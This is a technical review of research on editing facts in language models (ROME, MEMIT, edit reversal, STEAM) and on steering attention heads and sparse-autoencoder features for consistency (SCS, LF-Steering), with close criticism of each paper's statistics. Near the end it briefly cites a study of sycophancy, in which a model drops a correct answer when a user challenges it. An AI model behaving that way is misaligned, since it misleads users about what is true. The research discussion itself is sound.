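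The main score is also lenient. A model that retained nothing of a fact would still rank the old object above the new one some of the time, perhaps half, and more often if the old objects are more common words. The 1,700 test facts had only 204 different old objects, so a mask that favoured a few common answers could score well, though the result on new relations suggests that this doesn't fully explain the score. In Llama-3.2-3B, the old object had an average probability of about 0.00002 even before editing, so the model would hardly ever write it, and ranking it above the new object is weak evidence of what the model has stored. The paper doesn't report how often the unedited models ranked the old object higher, which would show how high the score could reasonably go.

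Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reversed edits without any training. They used singular value decomposition to split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, then removed the largest few. In GPT-2 XL the ROME update nearly coincides with the largest piece (cosine similarity 0.98), while in Llama 3 it spreads over several. They tested the method on 310 edited facts, removing up to 15 pieces. The model's next token then matched the original model's in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B.

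This procedure used facts only to choose how many pieces to drop, so it could hardly have supplied the answers. But some of the matches have little to do with facts. For the prompt "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at", Qwen2.5's output began with "the age of" both before editing and after the reversal. Removing an edit also doesn't always bring back the old answer. Llama 3's original answer for the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship was Canada. An edit changed it to Belgium, and the reversal changed it to the United States.

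Both methods change the edited weights, so neither can show whether the edited model, left unchanged, could still have produced the old answer. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. Instead of changing the weights, they learn a short input prefix, the same for every fact, and place it before the question. With this prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's on 80% of facts not used to train the prefix, across three models and five editing methods, including AlphaEdit. With a prefix of ordinary text tokens, the predictions matched on 49%.

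This is the strongest evidence that old answers survive in the edited model. However, a learned prefix also raised the recall of facts in unedited models by 54% in relative terms, so some of the 80% may come from a general boost to recall.

Fine-tuning an edited model can remove the edit without restoring the original answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a case where fine-tuning removed the edited answer, "Philadelphia", and the model said "London" instead of the original "Paris". In such cases, the model often falls back on a more common word of the same kind. If the edit had only suppressed the old answer, removing the edit should have brought that answer back. But fine-tuning changes much else in a model, so it may have destroyed the old fact along with the edit.

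*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive further training less well than facts learned in pretraining. The paper suggests that an edit sits mostly in the layer that was changed, while ordinary knowledge is spread over several. If so, editing one layer would leave much of the support for the old answer intact. Together, these experiments suggest that most ROME and MEMIT edits suppress the old answer rather than replace it. They don't show that every old fact survives, and the reversal methods fail on 6% to 40% of edits.

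### Old answers that return in context

An old answer can also come back without any learned mask or prefix. Xie, Cao and colleagues (*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, 2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. They used ROME to change Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

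The tests used three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. With the Wikipedia summary, Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55% after ROME and 53% after MEMIT. With the question, it did so in 35% to 38% of cases across the three methods.

These rates exaggerate how common the problem is, because the researchers kept only prompts on which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted. Every prompt also opens with text about the old answer, which a model could copy. One repeats "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by". Repeating a third company's name instead would show how much of the effect is copying.

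To find where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on a prompt with and without the opening text, then copied single residual-stream vectors from the run with that text into the run without it. In early layers, copying the vector at the subject's last token lowered the probability of the new answer. In later layers, copying the vector at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one.

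The logit lens suggested two separate causes. At the subject's last token, the opening text weakened the new answer, but the old answer never became stronger than the new one in the early layers. The weakening fits the formula for ROME, since text before the subject changes the subject's key and can therefore reduce the edit's effect. Particular attention heads later wrote the old answer into the final position.

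The researchers then switched off the heads that most promoted the old answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore do contribute to the old answer, but most of the probability it lost went to other words. Heads that copy "Joe Biden" from earlier in the prompt would produce the same result, so this is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it seems.

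They also split the heads' output matrices into directions and examined the 5% that most raised the old answer. In one head in layer 27, the old answer was among these directions' top five tokens in 64% of cases, and the new answer in 5%. This comparison is biased toward the old answer because of how the directions were chosen. Removing such directions from the important heads modestly lowered the old answer's probability, from 61% to 53%.

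Later attention carries the new answer in the overattention account and the old answer here. Both findings can be true, since each layer has many heads and the prompts differ. But together they mean that an editing method can't fix the problem just by weakening later attention.

### STEAM: bring the edit closer to existing knowledge

Suppression would leave an edited fact competing with what the model already knows. Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *STEAM* that the model also represents edited facts separately from existing ones. For an edit such as moving the Eiffel Tower to London, they compared the edited model's residual stream on the Eiffel Tower prompt with the original model's on facts it already knew about London, such as the location of Big Ben. In plots reduced to three dimensions, the edited fact followed a separate path. Using the logit lens, they also found that the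 probability of "London" rose gradually through the layers for the familiar facts but jumped in the middle layers for the edited one.

Some of this is expected. ROME tunes one layer to produce the new answer, so the probability should jump soon after that layer. Facts about different subjects also have different vectors. A better comparison would use an ordinary fact about London that the researchers left out of the reference set.

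STEAM, their remedy, changes how ROME searches for the new value. It averages the residual-stream vectors from known facts about the new object to get an anchor φ for each layer, then adds a penalty to the search:

penalty = λ × average over layers 13 to 17 of [1 − cos(h, φ)]

Here h is the vector the edited fact would produce at that layer, and λ is 5. The penalty is zero when h points the same way as the anchor. Building a good anchor requires at least 32 known facts about the new object, which ruled out about a fifth of the test edits for GPT-J. Anchors for new or obscure objects would be even harder to build.

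STEAM made GPT-J, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B better at answering questions that combine an edit with another fact. Scores rose by 2.0 to 5.7 points, and the largest gain was from 41.7% to 47.4%. Paraphrase scores changed by no more than a point, but they were already between 96% and 99.5% on CounterFact's lenient score. We therefore can't tell from these results whether moving an edit closer to existing knowledge makes free-text answers more consistent.

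### What a suppressed answer means for consistency

An edit seems to suppress the old answer most strongly on the prompt used to make it. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 ROME edits and compared the edited model's next token with the original model's. On the prompts used for editing, the tokens matched in 0% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 5% for Mistral-7B and 0% for Llama-3-8B. On reworded prompts, they matched in 21%, 31% and 28%. Some of those matches will be generic words such as "the", so the figures don't measure exactly how often the old answer returned.

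An edit can therefore make a model less consistent, because a model that always gave the old answer may afterwards give the new one to some wordings of the question and the old one to others.

An edit may not need to erase the old fact to withstand prompts that cast doubt on the new one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports two tests with such prompts, run on 120 edits. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 36% and 7%, while the steering method SAKE scored 99% on both. On Llama-2-7B, ROME scored 3% and 41%, and SAKE scored 92% and 96%. SAKE doesn't change the weights, so the old fact must still be fully stored in them. Its edits held up much better, probably because it fits each one to many paraphrases instead of a single prompt.

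## Can the attention heads linked to inconsistency be found and adjusted?

Methods such as ROME and SAKE change one fact at a time, so fixing a model that is sensitive to wording on thousands of questions would take thousands of edits. Yang and colleagues tried a more general repair in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, first published in August 2024. They looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B that make its answers depend on wording and applied a fixed adjustment to correct them. The paper did not name the method, but *LF-Steering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later called it semantic consistency steering, or SCS.

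SCS takes its way of finding attention heads from one earlier technique and its way of calculating the adjustment from another.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) aimed to make LLaMA-7B repeat fewer popular misconceptions. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones. On TruthfulQA, the probes were 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers. The activations seemed to contain information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

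To use that information, the researchers ran the model on 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and recorded every attention head's output at the last token. They trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3%. The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024, and shifted their outputs each time the model generated a token:

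x̂ = x + ασθ

Here x is the head's normal output, θ is the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction, and α is the strength of the shift (15 in the main experiments).

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always writing "I have no comment". Shifting the selected heads raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while shifting them in random directions gave 31.2%. Shifting all the heads gave 35.4%, so selecting heads also helped. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%.

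SCS also builds on mean-centring, from *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023). A model's activations don't average to zero. Their average over any set of texts contains a large offset that all text shares, so adding this average to the model mostly adds the offset. The method therefore subtracts the average over ordinary training text from the average over texts with the desired property. On six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the centred vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy to 45.7%, compared with 29.2% for uncentred ones.

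### How SCS works

The first step is to collect and label pairs of paraphrases. For each classification task, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 versions of the instruction, such as "Measure the polarity of this sentence" for sentiment. They used 24 versions to build the edit and kept six for testing. Combining a training example with each of the 24 instructions gives 24 prompts, or 276 possible pairs. They labeled a pair c = 1 if Llama-2-7B's answers to the two prompts matched and c = 0 if they didn't. For free-text answers, GPT-4 decided whether they matched. They then sampled 250 pairs of each kind. The labels record only agreement, so this step doesn't require correct answers.

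The second step is to find the components whose outputs best predict the label. For each attention head and each MLP layer, the researchers took the outputs at the last token of both prompts, p and q, and joined them into one long vector:

f(h, p, q) = [h(p); h(q)]

They trained a linear probe on 400 pairs to predict c from this vector and measured its accuracy on the other 100. They kept the K components with the most accurate probes.

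Finally, each chosen component gets a constant bias, which is its average output on prompts from consistent pairs minus its average output on all prompts:

b = (1/N) Σ h(p) over pairs with c = 1 − (1/M) Σ h(p) over all pairs

ĥ = h + αb

N is the number of consistent pairs, M is the total number of pairs, and α was 5 in the main experiments. The same b applies to every later prompt.

Since half of the sampled pairs were consistent, the average over all prompts lies about halfway between the consistent and inconsistent averages. The bias is therefore half the difference between those two averages:

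b ≈ ½(mean over consistent pairs − mean over inconsistent pairs)

Li and colleagues would have used this same direction, with "consistent" and "inconsistent" in place of "true" and "false". Mean-centring was designed for cases with no opposite set of examples, but SCS has one, so centring changes only the length of the vector here. With α = 5, the edit moves each output by 2.5 times the distance between the two averages.

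### What the probe can detect

Yang and colleagues assume that a component causes the disagreement if its outputs predict whether the answers agree, but a probe only shows a correlation. A late attention head could carry an answer that earlier layers had already determined, and its output would then predict the disagreement without causing it. The results fit this possibility, since probes in the first layers were about 50% accurate, which is chance, while the accurate probes were concentrated between layers 11 and 32, closer to the output.

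There is also a problem with the form of the probe. A linear probe computes one weighted sum over the first output and another over the second, then adds them. It can't compare the two outputs directly. Suppose a head's output is simply +1 when the model is about to answer yes and −1 when it is about to answer no:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Do the answers match? |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes |
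| −1 | −1 | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | No |
| −1 | +1 | No |

This head's two outputs completely determine the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right, for example by predicting a match only when both outputs are +1. Measuring agreement would require the product of the two outputs or the distance between them.

Accurate probes must therefore rely at least partly on something present in each prompt separately. One candidate is difficulty, since a model that is unsure about a question is more likely to change its answer. Another is the instruction itself, since the same 24 instructions appear in the training and test pairs and a probe could learn to recognise one that often produces odd answers. Inference-time intervention labels each text as true or false, whereas SCS labels pairs, and the same prompt can belong to both a consistent pair and an inconsistent one. This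 makes it much less clear what an average over "consistent prompts" represents in SCS.

Chance also affects which components are selected. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers, and the researchers ranked all of them on only 100 pairs. Even if none of the probes had learned anything, the top 25 would score about 60% or more. Chance could easily affect which heads in the later layers are selected, though it doesn't explain why the best probes cluster in those layers.

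The paper also concludes that attention heads matter more than MLP layers, because most of the chosen components were heads. But heads make up 97% of the candidates, so 25 components drawn at random would usually include about 24 heads.

### Results on Llama-2-7B

The researchers built three classification tests from existing datasets. In RobustSST2, the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative; in RobustMRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing; and in RobustBOOLQ, it answers yes/no questions about a passage. They also used two sets of free-text questions from PopQA, one about the sports people play and one about capital cities. The table shows accuracy in percent. For the classification tests, the figure in brackets is the standard deviation of accuracy across instructions (lower is better). For the PopQA sets, it is the average cosine similarity between answers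 (higher is better).

| Test set | Cases | Unedited | SCS | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | 1,000 | 46.40 (10.55) | 57.50 (5.10) | 81.80 (3.87) |
| RobustSST2 | 872 | 85.66 (4.88) | 89.90 (4.54) | 91.39 (1.94) |
| RobustMRPC | 408 | 67.15 (5.36) | 68.62 (4.47) | 80.14 (2.40) |
| PopQA sport | 3,829 | 50.83 (0.79) | 53.20 (0.80) | 74.03 (0.95) |
| PopQA capital | 4,515 | 73.33 (0.73) | 74.36 (0.77) | 70.89 (0.91) |

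SCS improved every figure, with large gains on RobustBOOLQ. But the edited Llama-2's 57.5% accuracy there is poor for yes/no questions. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the original dataset, reports that always answering "yes" gets 62.31% of the test questions right. If RobustBOOLQ has a similar balance of answers, a model that always answered "yes" would be more accurate than the edited Llama-2, and perfectly consistent.

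The unedited model's accuracy of 46.4% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either it leaned towards "no", or some of its answers were neither yes nor no. In both cases, an edit that made "yes" more likely would raise accuracy and make the results more similar across instructions. The paper doesn't report how often each model answered "yes", which would show whether this happened.

The result on RobustMRPC raises the same suspicion. *GLUE* (2018) reports that 68% of the sentence pairs in the original dataset are equivalent. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives the share in the 408-pair development set as 68.4%, or 279 pairs. RobustMRPC also has 408 cases, and if the balance is the same, a model that always answers "equivalent" would get 279 right. SCS got 280 right, and the unedited model got 274.

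Accuracy spread is a weak measure of consistency, and the way the researchers chose their test prompts adds noise. For each question, they ran the unedited model with all six test instructions. If the answers matched, they kept one prompt at random, and if they differed, they kept one prompt for each distinct answer. This seems to leave each test case with a single instruction, so each instruction's accuracy comes from a different set of questions. With 408 cases spread over six instructions, each accuracy would rest on about 68 cases and vary by about 5.7 points by chance. The fall from 5.36 to 4.47 on RobustMRPC is then too small to be meaningful. On RobustBOOLQ, chance would produce a spread of about 3.9 points, so the fall from 10.55 to 5.10 probably reflects a real change.

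The selection also puts the unedited model at a disadvantage. If it answers a question correctly with five of the six instructions, the test keeps one right answer and one wrong one, so the model scores 50% on that question instead of 83%. An edit that only changed which instruction causes the mistake would score 83% on average without improving the model. The random controls are evidence against this explanation for RobustMRPC, because they lowered accuracy there, but the paper reports no controls for the other sets.

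### Random components and random directions

Two controls test whether the choice of components and the direction of the edit matter. In one, Yang and colleagues applied the method to the same number of randomly chosen components. In the other, they kept the original components but replaced the biases with random numbers from a normal distribution.

| RobustMRPC | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
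| Unedited | 67.15 | 5.36 |
| SCS | 68.62 | 4.47 |
| Random components | 61.51 | 10.86 |
| Random direction | 64.46 | 6.20 |

Both controls did worse than the unedited model, so SCS isn't equivalent to an arbitrary disturbance. But this doesn't show that the chosen heads cause inconsistency. If the random components came from the whole model, some were in early layers, where a change passes through more layers before it reaches the output and has more chances to do damage. A fairer control would draw them only from layers 11 to 32. The damage from random directions may also depend on their size. Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, and a random direction was harmless at its best setting.

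Reversing the sign of the bias would be more informative. This should make the answers less consistent if the direction represents consistency, but could make them agree on the other answer if the direction only favours one.

Adjusting random heads gives erratic results in other work too. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) adjusts heads in models that answer questions about images, to help them identify relations such as left and right. Steering heads chosen by causal analysis improved accuracy by more than the variation between runs. Steering the same number of random heads produced changes mostly within that variation, which was large. Yang and colleagues report only one figure for each control, so the size of this variation for SCS is unknown.

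In the tests reported in *LF-Steering*, searching for individual heads gained little accuracy over shifting one well-chosen layer. *LF-Steering* compared SCS with two simpler methods that add a vector to a whole layer instead of to selected heads. ActAdd gets its vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and CAA averages over many pairs. ActAdd reached 55.70% on RobustBOOLQ and 89.44% on RobustSST2, close to SCS's 57.50% and 89.90%. On PopQA sport, it scored 57.31%, compared with 53.20% for SCS. CAA was slightly more accurate than SCS on both PopQA sets. SCS had a clearly smaller spread on RobustBOOLQ, at 5.10 points, compared with 9.58 for CAA and 11.63 for ActAdd. It was also safer than ActAdd, which lowered accuracy on RobustMRPC to 49.50%.

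### How many components, and how strongly?

Yang and colleagues tried values of K from 5 to 55 on RobustSST2. Accuracy peaked at 25 components and declined from 35 onwards. Other studies that use probes to choose heads have adjusted very different proportions of them. Li and colleagues shifted about 5% of the heads in LLaMA-7B, while *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) reports the best results with 38%, in two reasoning models and for a different purpose.

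For the strength α, the results on RobustSST2 were:

| α | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | 85.66 | 4.88 |
| 1 | 89.90 | 4.54 |
| 3 | 89.90 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 89.90 | 4.54 |
| 7 | 88.53 | 5.09 |
| 9 | 83.48 | 7.50 |

The researchers conclude that SCS improves both accuracy and consistency for any α from 1 to 7, but at 7 the spread is larger than in the unedited model. The results for α = 1 and α = 5 are identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for a fivefold difference in strength and may be a mistake in the table. The researchers also tuned both settings on RobustSST2 and mention no separate validation set, so the RobustSST2 results may be slightly inflated.

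### Why a constant shift cannot bring two prompts together

SCS adds the same bias to every prompt. If a head's output is h for one wording and h′ for another, the difference between them after the edit is

(h + αb) − (h′ + αb) = h − h′

The edit moves both outputs by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. Whether the edit can make the answers agree depends on how the rest of the model processes those outputs.

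Suppose first that the later layers act as a linear readout. They turn the output into a margin m = w·h + c, and the model answers yes if m is positive. The edit then adds the same number, s = αw·b, to every margin. With s = 1, three pairs of paraphrases would change as follows:

| Correct answer | Margins before | Answers before | Margins after | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.5, −0.3 | yes, no | +1.5, +0.7 | yes, yes |
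| No | −0.4, −0.6 | no, no | +0.6, +0.4 | yes, yes |
| No | −0.8, −1.2 | no, no | +0.2, −0.2 | yes, no |

The edit repairs the first pair. It leaves the second pair consistent but makes both answers wrong, and it makes the third pair inconsistent. In each row, the distance between the margins stays the same.

Adding s to every margin is equivalent to moving the boundary between yes and no from 0 to −s. A pair disagrees when its margins fall on opposite sides of the boundary, so inconsistency falls if fewer pairs straddle the new boundary than the old one. A large enough shift removes inconsistency completely by making the model answer yes to everything. Sadanandan and Behzadan's medical model ended up doing this when they trained it only for consistency.

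Moving the boundary can still improve the model. If a model leans towards "no" for every wording, many questions whose answer is yes will sit close to the boundary, where a small change in phrasing can flip the answer. Correcting the lean would then improve both accuracy and consistency. This plausibly explains the RobustBOOLQ result, given how low the unedited score was. If so, SCS corrected a bias towards one answer, which doesn't require finding the source of the model's sensitivity to wording. The small gains on PopQA fit this explanation, because such a correction would be hard to extend to a dataset whose possible answers include every capital city.

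Real transformers aren't linear, so the argument may not hold for SCS. Suppose a unit in a later MLP layer outputs max(0, x), and two paraphrases give it inputs of 0.5 and 0.2. A shift of −1 makes both inputs negative, so the unit outputs 0 for both. If the original difference came only from wording, the edit has removed a source of inconsistency. Edits to several layers could also combine to have this effect, because the first shift changes the inputs to later components. Yang and colleagues report only the final answers, but researchers could test this by measuring the distance between paraphrases in later layers with and without the edit.

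*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much a model's output can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The main factor in that bound is the distance between the prompts' internal activations. The paper's proposed intervention overwrites one prompt's activation with the other's at a chosen layer, which makes the distance zero. This is useful as an experiment, but a deployed model normally receives only one wording, so there is no second activation to copy.

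A practical method would need an adjustment that depends on the prompt. SAKE's linear map, h → Ah + b, is one example. It changes the difference between two activations from h − h′ to A(h − h′), which can be smaller, whereas SCS adds only b and so leaves the difference unchanged.

### Editing or steering?

Yang and colleagues classify SCS as model editing and group it with ROME among the locate-then-edit methods. They also say it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes steering the same way. *LF-Steering*, which has the same lead author as the original paper, describes SCS as activation steering.

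A constant bias can be either. Li and colleagues point out that however many heads they shift in a layer, the total effect is to add one fixed vector to the residual stream. They can therefore store it as the bias term of the layer's attention output:

biasₗ = α Σ Qσθ

The sum is over the chosen heads in layer l, and the matrix Q converts a head's output into a residual-stream vector. They released a version of Llama-2-7B with the shift built in. An SCS edit could be stored the same way, adding at most 4,096 numbers for the attention heads in each edited layer. The stored edit acts at every token position, so it matches the steering version exactly only if steering is also applied at every position.

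Steering is easier to undo or adjust than a stored bias, because the operator can change α for each request, while the bias stays on. SCS makes the same change to every input in both forms, whereas ROME's update, although permanent, has a large effect only on inputs whose keys overlap with the edited subject's.

The same arithmetic means that SCS depends little on individual heads once it has calculated the biases. The outputs of all the heads in a layer add together, so moving a bias from one head to another in the same layer would not change the result. The choice of head affects only which vector the method adds to the layer.

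### Effects on other tasks

The bias applies to everything the model does, so side effects are a particular concern. Yang and colleagues tested the model edited for RobustMRPC on four unrelated datasets, using 500 examples from each. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 70.2% (one more correct answer) on sorting news articles by topic, and from 88.6% to 89.4% (four more) on film reviews. On the two summarisation datasets, the ROUGE score fell from 21.36 to 21.14 on one and rose from 14.28 to 14.45 on the other.

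The researchers see this as a sign that the method generalises. The result shows that the edit did little harm, but they didn't measure whether answers on the new tasks became more consistent. They also chose the edit that changed accuracy by only six cases on its own test. The RobustBOOLQ edit, which changed far more answers, would have been a harder test of side effects. They acknowledge that the paper includes no standard locality test.

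Another steering study suggests that these tests matter. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge an argument's validity regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. As the steering gets stronger, performance drops sharply on factual knowledge but often holds up better on formal logic.

### Fine-tuning does better, at a higher cost

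For comparison, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 examples per task, as many as SCS used. Fine-tuning beat SCS by 24.3 points on RobustBOOLQ and 20.8 points on PopQA sport, and it was more consistent on all five datasets. SCS was more accurate only on PopQA capital, by 74.36% to 70.89%, though the fine-tuned model's answers there were still more similar to each other (0.91 against 0.77).

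Fine-tuning learns from the correct answers, while SCS learns only from agreement, so the comparison reflects more than consistency. Part of the 81.8% on RobustBOOLQ presumably comes from learning the task, including how to reply with a plain yes or no.

SCS uses much less compute than fine-tuning. On RobustBOOLQ it took 0.14 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning took 1.68, or 12 times as much. The largest ratio was 23, on RobustMRPC. But no fine-tuning run took more than 2.8 GPU-hours, so the saving matters mainly to someone who has to repeat the process many times or work with a much larger model.

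SCS adds almost nothing to models that have already been fine-tuned. On RobustSST2, it raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 91.39% to 91.51%, which is one more correct answer. On RobustBOOLQ, accuracy stayed at 81.80% and the standard deviation fell from 3.87 to 3.63.

### Newer models

All of these results come from the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. No replication of SCS on a newer model seems to have appeared by December 2026. *LF-Steering* uses the same model and copies the SCS results from the original paper instead of rerunning the method. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes SCS in detail and repeats the original paper's statement that the method performs worse than fine-tuning, but doesn't include it in its experiments.

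Researchers have used parts of this method on other problems. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probes to find directions linked to sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer after the user challenges it. Steering attention heads along these directions reduced how often this happened from 40.7% to 34.4% in one model and from 51.7% to 25.0% in another. Steering MLP layers was less effective and sometimes made the problem worse. This is better evidence for choosing heads over MLP layers than the SCS paper's count of components, although it concerns sycophancy rather than inconsistency.

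Steering can also come much closer to fine-tuning than SCS did. In the study of valid arguments, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 94.99% on English examples when steered and 98.57% when fine-tuned, on a measure that penalises a model for being swayed by believable conclusions. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.25% when steered and 98.78% when fine-tuned. But steering that works for one behaviour may not work as well for another. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which tests CAA on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour, cites earlier findings that steering's effects vary widely between behaviours and are sometimes the opposite of what the researchers intended.

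## Does adjusting finer-grained features work better than adjusting whole heads?

SCS shifts the entire output of each attention head it selects. If a head carries several kinds of information, the shift changes all of them, including those unrelated to consistency. LF-Steering, which several of the same researchers published in 2025, instead splits one layer's activations into smaller parts, called features, and raises only some of them. On Llama-2-7B, it was far more accurate than SCS on two of the five test sets and about as accurate on the other three. The evidence that it makes answers more consistent is weaker.

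### Why one component carries several features

Llama-2-7B's residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position, but the model has to represent many more concepts than that. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents concepts as overlapping directions. A single number in the vector is then polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts.

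For example, a vector of two numbers can hold three concepts if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is −0.5 for both the second and third concepts, so it can't distinguish them. But if only one concept is present at a time, the whole vector still shows which one it is. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) similarly relies on only a few concepts being present at once. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few features from a large learned set.

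LF-Steering uses the TopK version from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024):

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation and b is a learned offset. The encoder, W_enc, scores every feature, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, contains one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by its feature's score and sums the results to get the reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

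In the example above, an activation of (−1, 1.74) is twice the second concept's direction. If the encoder uses the same three directions and b is zero, the scores are about −1, 2 and −1. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the score of 2 and reconstructs the activation almost exactly.

An SAE learns features without labeled concepts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Some features never become active. Gao and colleagues found that this could happen to up to 90% of features, though their countermeasures cut the share to 7% in their largest SAE. Reconstruction also loses information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with that SAE's output, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of the compute.

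### How LF-Steering works

Yang and colleagues first apply the probes from SCS to whole layers and choose the layer whose probe is most accurate. Accuracy was about 65% in the early layers and higher in layers 17 to 32. As with SCS, the probes in these later layers may only be detecting an answer that the model has already computed.

They then train a TopK SAE on that layer's activations for general web text. The SAE turns each activation vector of 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. The paper doesn't report how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations or how many of its features are dead.

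To find the relevant features, the researchers collect 500 pairs in which the model answers one wording, u, correctly and a paraphrase, v, incorrectly. They take the features at the last token of each prompt and average the absolute differences:

g = (1/500) Σ |z(u) − z(v)|

They select the features whose average difference is above a threshold t, which they set to 0.1. When a new prompt q arrives, the method finds the selected features that are already active and raises each one:

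zᵢ(q) → zᵢ(q) + αgᵢ

The strength α is 20, so every adjusted feature rises by more than 2. Inactive features stay at zero, so the adjustment depends on the prompt, unlike in SCS.

The published equations don't show how the changed features get back into the model. The method could decode only the change and add it to the original activation, or it could replace the activation with the new reconstruction, which would also introduce the SAE's errors. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this problem in their experiments by adding the reconstruction error back. If Yang and colleagues didn't avoid it, a fair baseline would be Llama-2 with the SAE in place but no features raised.

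### Results against ActAdd, CAA and SCS

ActAdd and CAA shift a whole layer by the difference between contrasting prompts, using one pair for ActAdd and many for CAA. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give the standard formula for CAA:

v = (1/|X|) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

X is a set of questions, and a is the layer's activation when question x is followed by an answer that shows the desired behaviour (y₊) or one that doesn't (y₋). Yang and colleagues applied both methods to the layer they chose for LF-Steering, using contrasting examples from each dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent on the SCS test sets. The figure in brackets is the standard deviation across instructions for the first three sets (lower is better) and the cosine similarity between answers for the PopQA sets (higher is better).

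| Test set | Unedited | ActAdd | CAA | SCS | LF-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBOOLQ | 46.40 (10.55) | 55.70 (11.63) | 53.90 (9.58) | 57.50 (5.10) | 66.40 (3.39) |
| RobustSST2 | 85.66 (4.88) | 89.44 (4.51) | 86.46 (4.71) | 89.90 (4.54) | 90.13 (3.14) |
| RobustMRPC | 67.15 (5.36) | 49.50 (17.44) | 68.38 (4.77) | 68.62 (4.47) | 68.38 (4.41) |
| PopQA sport | 50.83 (0.79) | 57.31 (0.79) | 53.78 (0.79) | 53.20 (0.80) | 64.43 (0.78) |
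| PopQA capital | 73.33 (0.73) | 73.83 (0.79) | 75.03 (0.81) | 74.36 (0.77) | 75.19 (0.83) |

LF-Steering outperforms SCS most clearly on RobustBOOLQ and PopQA sport. It got only two more answers right than SCS on RobustSST2 and one fewer on RobustMRPC.

The RobustBOOLQ result is the first to exceed 62.31%, the score a model could get on the original dataset by always answering "yes". The spread of 3.39 points is no larger than chance would produce if each instruction covers about a sixth of the cases. The choice of instruction therefore no longer seems to affect average accuracy on RobustBOOLQ, although the wording could still change individual answers.

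On RobustMRPC, LF-Steering and CAA both got 279 of 408 cases right. A model that always answered "equivalent" would get the same score if the set has the same share of equivalent pairs as the original MRPC, so neither result shows much skill at the task. The two methods can't both have given that answer every time, because their spreads would then be identical, and they differ slightly.

The best evidence that accuracy can improve without consistency comes from PopQA sport, where accuracy rose by 13.6 points but the similarity between answers fell from 0.79 to 0.78. The paper reports an average gain of 4.5 points in semantic consistency on the two PopQA sets, and all of that gain comes from the questions about capitals.

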